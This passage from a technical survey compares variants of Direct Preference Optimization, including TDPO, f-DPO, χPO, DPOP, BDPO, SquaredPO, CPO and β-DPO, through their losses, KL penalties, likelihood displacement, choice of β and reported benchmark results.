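| f-DPO | any of a family | the stored pairs | none |
| χPO | chi-squared plus reverse KL | the stored pairs | none |

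A result for one of these is weak evidence about the others. Reverse and forward KL, for example, penalize different mistakes. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and the policy lowers the first one's probability to one in a million. The forward KL is then 6.2 and the reverse KL only 0.69. In the three-response example, the reverse KL was larger.

Adding forward KL to DPO takes much less computation. Apart from a constant, KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the average of −log π(y|x) over the reference model's responses, which is the loss of supervised fine-tuning on those responses. The reference model can generate them once, before training, or they can come from the preference data if the reference model wrote them. Song and colleagues list three papers from 2024 that add such a term. Forward KL has weaker theoretical support, though. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025),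 in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that DPO with this term can still shift too much probability to a rare response with a wrongly estimated reward, unless the set of possible policies is convex, which it is not for language models.

### TDPO: forward KL at every token

Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO) measures forward KL along the responses already in the dataset. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, define for each response y the sum

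S(y) = Σ_t KL(π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, y_<t)),

where y_<t is the part of the response before token t. At each position, the sum compares the two models' complete distributions over the next token, including the tokens that the stored response does not contain. This needs no sampling, because both models compute these distributions anyway when they score the response.

Their motivation was a pattern in DPO's drift. When they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, S grew much faster along the rejected responses than along the chosen ones. The first version of their method, TDPO1, includes the difference in the loss:

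−log σ(margin − β · [S(y_l) − S(y_w)]).

If S is 4 along the rejected response and 1 along the chosen one, then for the pair with a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1, the correction subtracts 0.3 from the margin. This raises the pair's weight from 0.378 to 0.450.

Although the formula looks like a KL penalty, Zeng and colleagues derive it by scoring each token on how much better it is than the reference model's average choice at that position. They subtract the average log-ratio under the reference model from the token's log-ratio, and this average equals the negative forward KL. As a result, S enters with opposite signs for the two responses. The TDPO1 loss falls when S(y_l) shrinks, as it would with a penalty, but it also falls when S(y_w) grows, so it rewards drift from the reference model along the chosen response.

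Zeng and colleagues noticed this and changed the loss. Their second version, TDPO2, is

−log σ(margin − αβ · [S(y_l) − sg(S(y_w))]),

where sg is again a stop-gradient and α sets the strength of the correction. S(y_w) still affects the pair's weight, but training no longer tries to increase it. What remains is a pressure against drift along the rejected response. Because this pressure sits inside the logarithm of σ, it also fades as the pair's margin grows, whereas the penalty in HyPO keeps its strength for as long as training lasts.

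On the film reviews, both versions of TDPO reached higher rewards than DPO at the same KL. Values of α of 1 or more made the reward harder to raise, and Zeng and colleagues settled on 0.5. They then trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 responses per prompt and computed their entropy, which is higher when the responses vary more.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
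|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO1 | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO2 | 67.3% | 4.92 |

A weak baseline may explain part of the eight-point gain in accuracy, which would be remarkable for a small change to the loss, especially alongside greater diversity. *Learning Where It Matters* reports 63.3% for plain DPO with a model of the same size on the same dataset, four points above the baseline here. The two set-ups may differ, but if better tuning of DPO can recover half the gain, the gain is weak evidence for the method.

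A later comparison was less favorable to TDPO. *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained two newer models with TDPO as a baseline for its own token-level method. Each model generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the training pair.

| Model and measure | Before training | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 47.0 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
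| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 25.3 | 46.0 | 37.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 35.9 | 29.1 | 34.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 51.1 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 38.1 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard | 40.8 | 58.6 | 46.7 | 55.7 |

Both versions improved on the starting models but scored two to twelve points below DPO on all six measures. Zhou and colleagues searched for TDPO's best settings within the range that its inventors recommend. Their DPO runs used settings from an extensive earlier search, so the comparison may still favor DPO. It also doesn't measure diversity, where TDPO's original advantage was large. But if TDPO's advantage in quality carried over to newer models and data, it should have appeared in at least one of the twelve comparisons.

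Despite its name, TDPO does not use token-level rewards to guide training, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *TGDPO*. Its derivation works token by token, but the preference label still applies to the whole response, and only the KL term is computed per token.

### f-DPO: changing the divergence

The derivation of DPO does not depend on reverse KL in particular. In f-DPO, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, the penalty can be any of a family of divergences, each defined by a convex function f. The divergence is the average of f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the reference model's responses. Huang and colleagues restate the main result: if π is the best policy for a reward r, then

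r(x, y) = β · f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where f′ is the derivative of f. The prompt term cancels between two responses, as it does in DPO. Writing z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), with z_w for the chosen response and z_l for the rejected one, the loss becomes

−log σ(β · f′(z_w) − β · f′(z_l)).

For reverse KL, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1. The 1 cancels, which gives the ordinary DPO loss. For forward KL, f(z) = −log z and f′(z) = −1/z. The method requires f′ to be undefined at zero, so that the optimal policy never assigns zero probability to a response that the reference model can generate.

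In principle, forward KL produces more varied policies. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the best policy under a forward KL penalty as

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (Z(x) − r(x, y)),

where Z(x) is again chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For two responses with rewards of 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, β = 0.1 gives the better response 95% under forward KL and 99.995% under reverse KL. At β = 1, the figures are 71% and 73%. The exponential in the reverse-KL solution nearly eliminates the worse response as β shrinks, while the fraction in the forward-KL solution leaves it a small share.

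A drawback of the training loss is that nearly all the reward for separating the pair comes from making the rejected response less likely. At the start of training, z is 1 for both responses. However likely the chosen response becomes, −1/z_w can rise only from −1 to 0, so with β = 0.1 it can add at most 0.1 to the difference inside σ. Lowering the rejected response's probability can add any amount. If that probability falls to a twentieth of its starting value, it adds 1.9.

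Zeng and colleagues tested this version in their Anthropic HH experiment. Its entropy was 4.71, close to TDPO's and far above DPO's 3.20, but its accuracy was only 54.7%, the lowest of the four methods. These results fit both halves of the theory, though they come from one run with one small model.

### χPO: penalising the ratio itself

Huang and colleagues argue that KL of either kind is too weak a restraint when the data cover few of the possible responses. Their method, χPO, uses the chi-squared divergence,

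D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · average over π_ref of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)².

Up to a constant, the chi-squared penalty is half the average of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a response that has become 200 times more likely enters the KL average as 5.3 and the chi-squared average as 200. In the first row of the three-response example, the reverse KL is 0.88 and the average ratio is 40.6. If the reference probability of the third response drops to one in a million, the KL rises to only 2.26, but the average ratio exceeds 40,000.

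Chi-squared alone does not fit into f-DPO, because its best policy can give some responses zero probability. Huang and colleagues therefore add reverse KL back in. The combined penalty replaces log z in the DPO loss with

φ(z) = z + log z,

and the loss for one pair becomes

−log σ(clip[β · φ(z_w) − β · φ(z_l)]).

The clip limits the difference to the range from −2R to 2R, where R is the largest reward. It also stops a pair from affecting training once the difference reaches 2R, so even a unanimous preference no longer changes the model indefinitely.

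The next table compares the three versions on the two earlier pairs with a log-ratio gap of 5, using β = 0.1. The clip does not affect the results.

| Version | Function of z | Loss at log-ratios +2 and −3 | Loss at log-ratios −1 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (reverse KL) | log z | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| f-DPO with forward KL | −1/z | 0.128 | almost 0 |
| χPO | z + log z | 0.256 | 0.460 |

DPO's loss is the same in both cases. Forward-KL f-DPO has a lower loss in the second, where both responses have become less likely, so it does not protect against likelihood displacement. χPO has a lower loss in the first, because the added z gives credit for raising the chosen response. With this term, a small change in the log-ratio changes φ by 1 + z times as much as it changes log z. The effect is similar to a β that grows as a response becomes more likely, although β itself stays fixed.

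χPO also has a strong theoretical guarantee. Let C be the average ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the responses of some other policy, which serves as the standard of comparison. C is 1 for the reference model itself and large for a policy that often writes things the reference model rarely does. With n training pairs and a suitable β, the average reward of the χPO policy falls short of the other policy's by at most a constant times

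√(C/n),

with high probability. χPO therefore competes with any policy that the data cover well, and halving the possible shortfall takes four times as many pairs. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst C among all the policies that the model could represent, even when the standard of comparison is close to the reference model.

In an example by Huang and colleagues, the reference model writes a safe response half the time, and that response has a reward of ½. It also has two rare responses, each with a probability of 1 in 2n. One has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, as do all the remaining responses. With n training pairs, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner can only pick the good one by chance. If it picks the wrong one, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO's best policy writes the worthless rare response 96%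 of the time. χPO's writes it 0.5% of the time and the safe response 99% of the time. A larger β helps DPO, but even the best value, around 0.15, gives the safe response a probability of only about 94%, because a stronger penalty also keeps the policy closer to the reference model's worthless common responses.

The guarantee depends on Huang and colleagues' assumption that the implicit rewards of any two responses, stored or not, differ by no more than a fixed bound. The assumption is needed because the χPO loss, like DPO's, covers only stored pairs. In the three-response example, the policy gives both stored responses the same ratio, so φ gives them the same value and the third response doesn't affect the χPO loss. At β = 0.05, the third response's implicit reward exceeds the others' by 0.28 under DPO and by 10.2 under χPO, so a bound of 2, for example, would rule out this policy for χPO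 but not for DPO. Clipping the loss doesn't enforce the bound on responses outside the data, so whether a real network satisfies it has to be tested.

The constant in front of √(C/n) also grows exponentially with R, and the ideal β depends on quantities that are unknown in advance. The guarantee requires the Bradley-Terry model, or at least preferences that come from a single score per response. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the same kind of guarantee for preferences without that structure, such as cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

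They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the smaller β, DPO collapsed while χPO lost only a few points. χPO also stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. Part of this difference comes from the scale of φ. At the start of training, where z = 1, the slope of φ is twice that of log z, so χPO at a given β begins like DPO at twice that β. This factor of two is unlikely to explain the whole difference at β = 0.005, but it means that rows with the same β are not strictly comparable.

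The two methods' best results, 56.5% and 55.8%, are too close to distinguish, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. On this task, χPO made training less sensitive to a small β and to repeated passes over the data, but it did not produce clearly better summaries than DPO at its usual settings. Unlike HyPO, χPO does not generate new text during training.

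## Does keeping the chosen response likely make training steadier?

χPO gives the policy some credit for raising the chosen response, but only as a by-product of its divergence. The simplest repair for likelihood displacement does this directly. It adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

−log σ(margin) − α · log π(y_w|x).

The loss now depends on the chosen response's probability as well as on the gap. For example, the DPO term is 0.474 whether the chosen and rejected log-ratios are +2 and −3 or −1 and −6. But with α = 1, the total loss is 3 higher for the second pair because its chosen response's log-probability is 3 lower.

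### What the likelihood term does to an update

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compare the two parts of the gradient. A training step raises log π(y_w|x) with strength β · σ(−margin) + α and lowers log π(y_l|x) with strength β · σ(−margin). At the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, these strengths are 1.05 and 0.05 at the start of training. The DPO term, β · σ(−margin), shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays the same.

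The earlier toy example, in which the tokens "Yes", "No" and "Never" have the vectors +2, −2 and −3, shows how this counters displacement. Training "No" over "Never" with DPO moves the hidden state by 0.05 × (+1) = +0.05, towards "Yes". The likelihood term moves it by α times the result of subtracting the probability-weighted average of all token vectors from the chosen token's vector. If the model gives "No" 85%, "Never" 10% and "Yes" 5%, the average is −1.9, so with α = 1 the term moves the hidden state by −0.1. This outweighs the DPO movement, and "Yes" becomes less likely. With α = 0.1 the term contributes only −0.01, so "Yes" gains probability at first. As it does, the average moves away from the vector for "No" and the term gets stronger, until the two movements balance with "Yes" at about 14%.

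A small α therefore limits displacement without preventing it. Cho and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to α when they plotted the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At α = 0.01 and 0.1, the plot looked like DPO's. At α = 1, the loss rewarded raising the chosen response's probability, and at α = 10, it favored moving far from the reference model.

The term also does nothing to keep the policy near the reference model. Forward KL, as described above, applies the same loss to responses that the reference model wrote, whereas chosen responses often come from people or other models. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under plain DPO, both responses became less likely. With the likelihood term, the chosen response's probability moved towards 100% and the rejected one's towards zero. Both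 methods ended with a large KL, so a policy can drift far from the reference model even while keeping the chosen response likely. An ordinary run would drift less, since so many passes over so little data encourage memorisation.

### DPO-Positive: a penalty below the reference probability

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Its loss is

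−log σ(margin − λ · max(0, −r_w)),

where r_w is the implicit reward of the chosen response. Above the reference probability, r_w is positive and the loss is the same as DPO's. Below it, the chosen response's log-ratio counts 1 + λ times as much as the rejected one's. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the pair at −1 and −6 has a penalty of 0.5, which cancels its margin and raises its loss from 0.474 to 0.693. (*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* is a different method with the same abbreviation: in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), the penalty falls on the reference model's own greedy response, for as long as the policy finds the rejected response likelier than the chosen one.)

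DPOP's penalty is inside σ, so a large enough fall in the rejected response's log-ratio can still offset it. With λ = 5, a drop of 1 in the chosen response's log-ratio is offset by a drop of 6 in the rejected one's. Cho and colleagues point out that sending the rejected response's probability to zero can still minimize the loss, whatever happens to the chosen one. In a toy task with four prompts and four responses each, DPOP stopped the chosen responses from falling but barely raised one of them, and some responses outside the data gained probability. DPOP did better in the 100-pass run, where the chosen response rose, the rejected one fell and KL stayed low.

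Their own proposal, Bounded DPO (BDPO), removes the incentive to keep pushing the rejected response down. In the margin, it replaces π(y_l|x) with a mixture,

λ · π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x),

which can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. Past that point, only raising the chosen response can reduce the loss. For a dataset with a single pair, it follows that the chosen response keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its original probability as long as the loss never rises above its starting value. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while one pair's loss rises, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.

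Cho and colleagues tested the four losses on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

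BDPO leads in every column, but the likelihood term and DPOP each beat DPO in only two of the three. IFEval has 541 instructions, so a single model's score has a standard error of nearly two points, and most of these differences are too small to interpret. Keeping the chosen response's probability high changed the training curves much more than the scores.

### SquaredPO: a β that rises as a response falls

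SquaredPO needs no extra term. It is a version of f-DPO with f(z) = (log z)²/2, where z is again the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and its loss is

−log σ(β · (log z_w)/z_w − β · (log z_l)/z_l).

This is the DPO loss with each response's β divided by z, the ratio of the response's probability to its reference probability. If the chosen response falls to half its reference probability, its effective β doubles. At a log-ratio of −1, a small rise in the chosen response's log-probability counts 5.4 times as much as in DPO. At +1, a small rise has almost no effect, and above +1 the loss pushes the response's probability back down.

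*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* gives a theoretical reason for this choice of f. Because the f-DPO loss uses only stored responses, the same loss follows from an objective that penalises drift on those responses alone. Under that objective, probability can move to an unseen response without penalty. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the stored ones, the best policy lowers every stored response to at most c times its reference probability, where c ≤ 1 is the point at which f is smallest. For DPO's reverse KL, c is 0.37, and for χPO it is 0.57. SquaredPO has c = 1, so the result no longer forces a decline. The paper proves that c ≥ 1 is necessary to avoid this kind of displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

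To measure displacement, the paper tracked the probability of individual chosen responses over four epochs (passes over the data). It counted how many of the responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so in every later one.

| Model and data | Method | Still falling after epoch 2 | After epoch 3 | After epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TL;DR | DPO | 99.99% | 99.74% | 99.63% |
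| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TL;DR | SquaredPO | 10.91% | 9.38% | 4.21% |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | DPO | 93.72% | 39.99% | 35.57% |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | SquaredPO | 25.56% | 6.24% | 1.64% |

In the Llama run, once a chosen response's likelihood began to fall under DPO, it almost never recovered. The pattern was weaker in the smaller Qwen model, so the 99.63% figure does not apply to DPO in general. SquaredPO also made chosen responses less likely on average, but by much less.

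Win rates on TL;DR against the untrained model followed the same pattern. DPO scored 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO scored 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%. SquaredPO was clearly steadier but never much better than the model it started from.

Part of that steadiness may come from SquaredPO's updates fading early. Both methods used β = 0.01. If the chosen response's probability doesn't change, DPO at this β reaches a margin of 2 only when the rejected response's log-ratio falls to −200. SquaredPO reaches the same margin at about −3.9, because its effective β for the rejected response rises as that log-ratio falls. Its updates therefore fade after a much smaller change to the model. DPO with a larger β would be a fairer comparison, though the paper did not tune either method's settings to favor SquaredPO.

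### Runs that collapsed without the likelihood term

The clearest evidence for the likelihood term comes from training on groups of responses. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models answer each prompt and a reward model score the answers. The top eight answers formed the positive group and the bottom eight formed the negative group. The paper compared single-pair DPO with four group losses. Margin compares the average implicit rewards of the two groups, and All-Pairs averages the DPO loss over all 64 pairings. MPO raises the positive group's share of a softmax over all the responses, and Softmax compares each positive response with the whole negative group.

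The table gives average benchmark scores at β = 2, with α = 1 where the term is present. The starting models scored 39.0 (OLMo-3-7B) and 27.9 (Gemma-3-4B).

| Loss | OLMo without term, best checkpoint | OLMo without term, end | OLMo with term, end | Gemma without term, end | Gemma with term, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, single pair | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 31.3 |
| Margin | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 | 8.6 | 29.7 |
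| MPO | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 | 15.6 | 30.3 |
| All-Pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 | 17.5 | 30.2 |
| Softmax | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 | 16.4 | 28.9 |

Without the term for keeping the chosen response likely, all four group losses improved OLMo for the first 200 to 300 steps, but its performance had collapsed by step 1,139. With the term, the runs improved steadily for most of training, although the Margin run's score fell from 49.8 at step 500 to 47.8 at the end. The implicit reward of the chosen responses fell sharply in the runs without the term and largely held up in the others, which suggests that displacement caused the collapse. Single-pair DPO did not collapse on OLMo, but on Gemma it ended below the starting model.

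Leng and colleagues ran the offline experiments without the term only at β = 2, the smallest of the four values they tried with it. A larger β might also have prevented some of the collapses. The term also teaches the model to imitate good answers, many of them from larger models. Fine-tuning OLMo on the positive responses alone raised its score to 42.7, so imitation probably accounts for some of the gain, though the best group runs scored about nine points higher.

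In a second experiment, a Qwen3-4B model wrote its own answers to mathematics problems during training, and a program checked them. Adding the term raised the best checkpoint's average by 0.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the loss. These figures understate the term's effect on stability because they leave out any collapse after the best checkpoint.

### When the KL penalty preserves the wrong order

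A likely chosen response can still be less likely than the rejected one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the RLHF objective itself permits this. Under its best policy,

log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) + Δr/β,

where Δr is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 8 lower for the chosen response, Δr is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The reward adds 5, which leaves the chosen response 3 behind. The KL penalty has preserved the reference model's mistake, and no amount of further optimisation of the same objective will remove it.

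Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if, for every pair,

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −Δr/β.

When this fails, they argue, RLHF ends up ranking the two responses in the wrong order, while DPO keeps widening the gap between them relative to the reference model. DPO's gradient weakens as that gap grows, and training may stop before the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one.

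The observation about KL is right, but the equivalence claim is too strong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the condition does. Their proof that the objectives diverge relies on the DPO loss always falling as the gap widens, which happens for any pair whose labels all agree, including pairs that satisfy the condition. If the labels instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, with some judges picking the worse response, the average DPO loss is lowest at RLHF's optimal policy. In the example, both methods would leave the chosen response 3 behind the rejected one. The objectives diverge because the labels are one-sided, and the condition affects only whether the shared optimum has the pair in the right order.

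With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in an UltraFeedback dataset violated the condition. The reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 47, while Δr/β averaged only 0.2, so whether a pair violates the condition depends mostly on which response is less probable under the reference model. Length must explain much of this, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, which usually makes a long answer less probable than a short one, however good it is.

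To enforce the right order, Yang and colleagues add a bonus to the RLHF objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)],

where the last average runs over the preference pairs. After an approximation, this leads to Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), with the loss

−log σ(margin − γ · [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The subtracted amount is fixed before training and raises the margin that a pair must reach. With a large enough γ, the best policy ranks every pair correctly. For whole responses, 1/π_ref is extremely large, so the experiments, which use a γ of 0.25, presumably rescale probabilities for length. CPO's loss still depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it corrects the order of a pair but does not address displacement.

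On AlpacaEval 2, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO then scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%, as rated by a newer judge. CPO therefore looks most useful when the reference model is poor.

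### Why the likelihood term can also lower scores

In an ablation for T-REG, Zhou and colleagues found that a plain likelihood term lowered scores, the opposite of the GroupDPO result. Their set-up differs from GroupDPO's in several ways, and no single difference clearly explains the conflict.

One possible explanation is the source of the responses. In T-REG's experiments, the model being trained wrote all the answers. Raising the likelihood of a model's own random samples has no effect on average, so the term that keeps the chosen response likely could steer training only because that response was the best of five. In GroupDPO's main experiments, the positive responses came from other models and could teach something new. But the term also helped when Qwen3-4B learned from its own answers, so the source can't be the whole explanation. A program had checked those answers for correctness,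 though, which makes them safer to imitate than answers picked by a reward model.

The strength of the likelihood term relative to the DPO term also matters, and it depends on β as well as α. Leng and colleagues divide both parts of the loss by the response's length and use a β of at least 2. At β = 2 and α = 1, the two terms push up the chosen response's likelihood equally hard at the start of training. With β = 0.1, the same α and no length correction, the likelihood term pushes 20 times as hard as the DPO term. A value of α that steadies training in one set-up can therefore turn another into little more than supervised fine-tuning.

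Finally, GroupDPO's collapses happened when training on groups, and its single-pair run on OLMo stayed stable without the likelihood term. Zhou and colleagues trained on single pairs with well-tuned settings, and plain DPO already improved both models greatly with those settings. The likelihood term had no collapse to prevent, so any distortion it caused would show up directly as a lower score.

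## What happens when β changes during training?

The methods so far keep β fixed, so someone has to choose it before training, but the best value varies widely between models and datasets. β-DPO and ε-DPO therefore adjust β during training. β-DPO sets it once per batch (the group of pairs used for one update), and ε-DPO sets it for every pair.

### How much the best fixed β varies

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two seven-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with five values of β. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, for Mistral, held-out accuracy.

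| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, held-out accuracy | Tulu 2, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no DPO | 7.57 | 50.0% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | degenerate text |

The usual β of 0.1 was not the best value for either model. Mistral did best at 0.01, where Tulu already scored below its starting point. The best values are also close to those at which training fails, and held-out accuracy does not reveal this. Mistral's held-out accuracy was highest at 0.005, although its win rate had dropped by four points.

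Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. At a small β, the policy changes the probabilities of a few tokens by very large factors. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, so answers became longer.

The best β also depends on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral with a stronger model from the same family as the reference, instead of a frozen copy of Mistral itself, the best β rose from 0.01 to 1 and the win rate rose to 20.25%. Tulu also did best at β = 1 when its reference model was a much larger Llama 3.

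In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of β also depends on the data. They compared ordinary pairs from Anthropic HH, which they call "low gap", with a "high gap" version in which a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B wrote the rejected responses. For Pythia 1.4B, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate on the low-gap data from 42% to 33%, but a larger β tended to help on the high-gap data.

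Their explanation is that pairs of similar responses are informative and justify large updates, while a small β leads to overfitting on pairs whose responses are easy to tell apart. But the two datasets also differ in who wrote the rejected responses. In the high-gap data, these resemble what the model being trained would write, so DPO lowers the probability of the model's own typical text. That alone could make a small β risky, whatever the quality of the pairs.

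### β-DPO: a new β for every batch

For each pair, β-DPO computes the margin M with a fixed base value β₀, usually 0.1. It then sets

β_batch = [1 + α · (mean M − M₀)] · β₀,

where the mean runs over the batch, α sets the strength of the adjustment and M₀ is a moving average of earlier batch means. After each batch, M₀ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new mean. A batch with unusually large margins gets a larger β, and one with unusually small margins gets a smaller β.

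With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch mean 0.5 above M₀ gives a β of 0.13, and one 0.5 below gives 0.07. A batch mean 2 below M₀ gives −0.02. β is negative whenever the batch mean is more than 1/α (here 1.67) below M₀, and the loss then falls as the rejected response becomes more likely relative to the chosen one.

A negative β should be rare in large random batches. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a deviation of 1.67 is almost seven standard deviations. With batches of four pairs, the standard deviation of the mean is 1, and about one batch in twenty would get a negative β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced ε-DPO, also criticises β-DPO for depending on how many pairs the hardware processes at once.

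Wu and colleagues set no lower limit on β in their equations or pseudocode, and the summary of their method in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) doesn't include one. The instructions for the β-DPO code, reproduced on the Ecosyste.ms page *A Novel Alignment Approach based on Information Fusion View*, use α = 0.6 in their example and don't include a limit either.

However, one of Wu and colleagues' experiments suggests that their runs had a lower limit on β. They replaced the moving average with constants, and M₀ = 10 gave a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 57.1% for the moving average. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so with α = 0.6 the formula would give β = −0.5 and train the model to favor the rejected responses. Even the smallest positive α they list, 0.2, would make β negative. A model trained that way could hardly have beaten plain DPO's 51.5%, so the code probably used a lower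 limit or a different scale.

If the limit was a small positive number, β would have stayed there until the average margin passed 8. The run would then have been close to DPO with a tiny fixed β plus β-DPO's filter, and it scored almost as well as the full method. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set a lower limit of 0.001 in their reimplementation, which still did much worse than plain DPO.

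The filter removes a fifth of each batch before the update. It draws the remaining 80% at random without replacement, giving each pair a weight proportional to

exp(−(M − M₀)² / (2σ²)),

where σ (here a number, not the logistic function) is a moving average of the standard deviation of the margins. If margins follow a normal distribution, a pair at M₀ has roughly a 94% chance of staying in the batch. The chance is 81% at one standard deviation from M₀, 31% at two and 3% at three. The filter therefore removes extreme pairs on both sides: those the policy already separates easily and those where it strongly disagrees with the label. It uses margins that DPO computes anyway, whereas many other filters need a separate reward model.

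### What β-DPO gains

Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Anthropic HH. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Changing β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filter only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

The changing β accounts for more of the gain than the filter in the larger model, but less in the smaller one. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the changing β alone added only 0.7 points, while the full method added 5.9. The improvements of more than 10% that the paper highlights are relative; for the largest model, the gain is 5.6 percentage points.

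β-DPO also held up better when the model sampled less likely tokens more often. At a sampling temperature of 1, its win rate was 54% and DPO's was 25%.

On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral-7B, but Mistral's raw win rate fell from 21.6% to 20.4%. The Mistral baseline also looks weak. *KL Penalty Control* cites 26.8%, higher than β-DPO's result, for plain DPO in the set-up that Wu and colleagues say they followed.

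The mixture test most closely matches the original motivation. Wu and colleagues mixed high-gap pairs into the low-gap data and compared a single fixed β with a β set for each pair and a β set for each batch. The per-pair version uses the same formula as the per-batch version, but with the pair's own M instead of the batch mean.

| Share of high-gap pairs | DPO | β set per pair | β set per batch |
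|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 20% | 50.6% | – | 56.2% |
| 30% | 48.0% | – | 51.3% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

Setting β per batch helped at every mixture, but it did not make training less sensitive to the data. Between the first and last rows, DPO lost 21 points and β-DPO lost 23.

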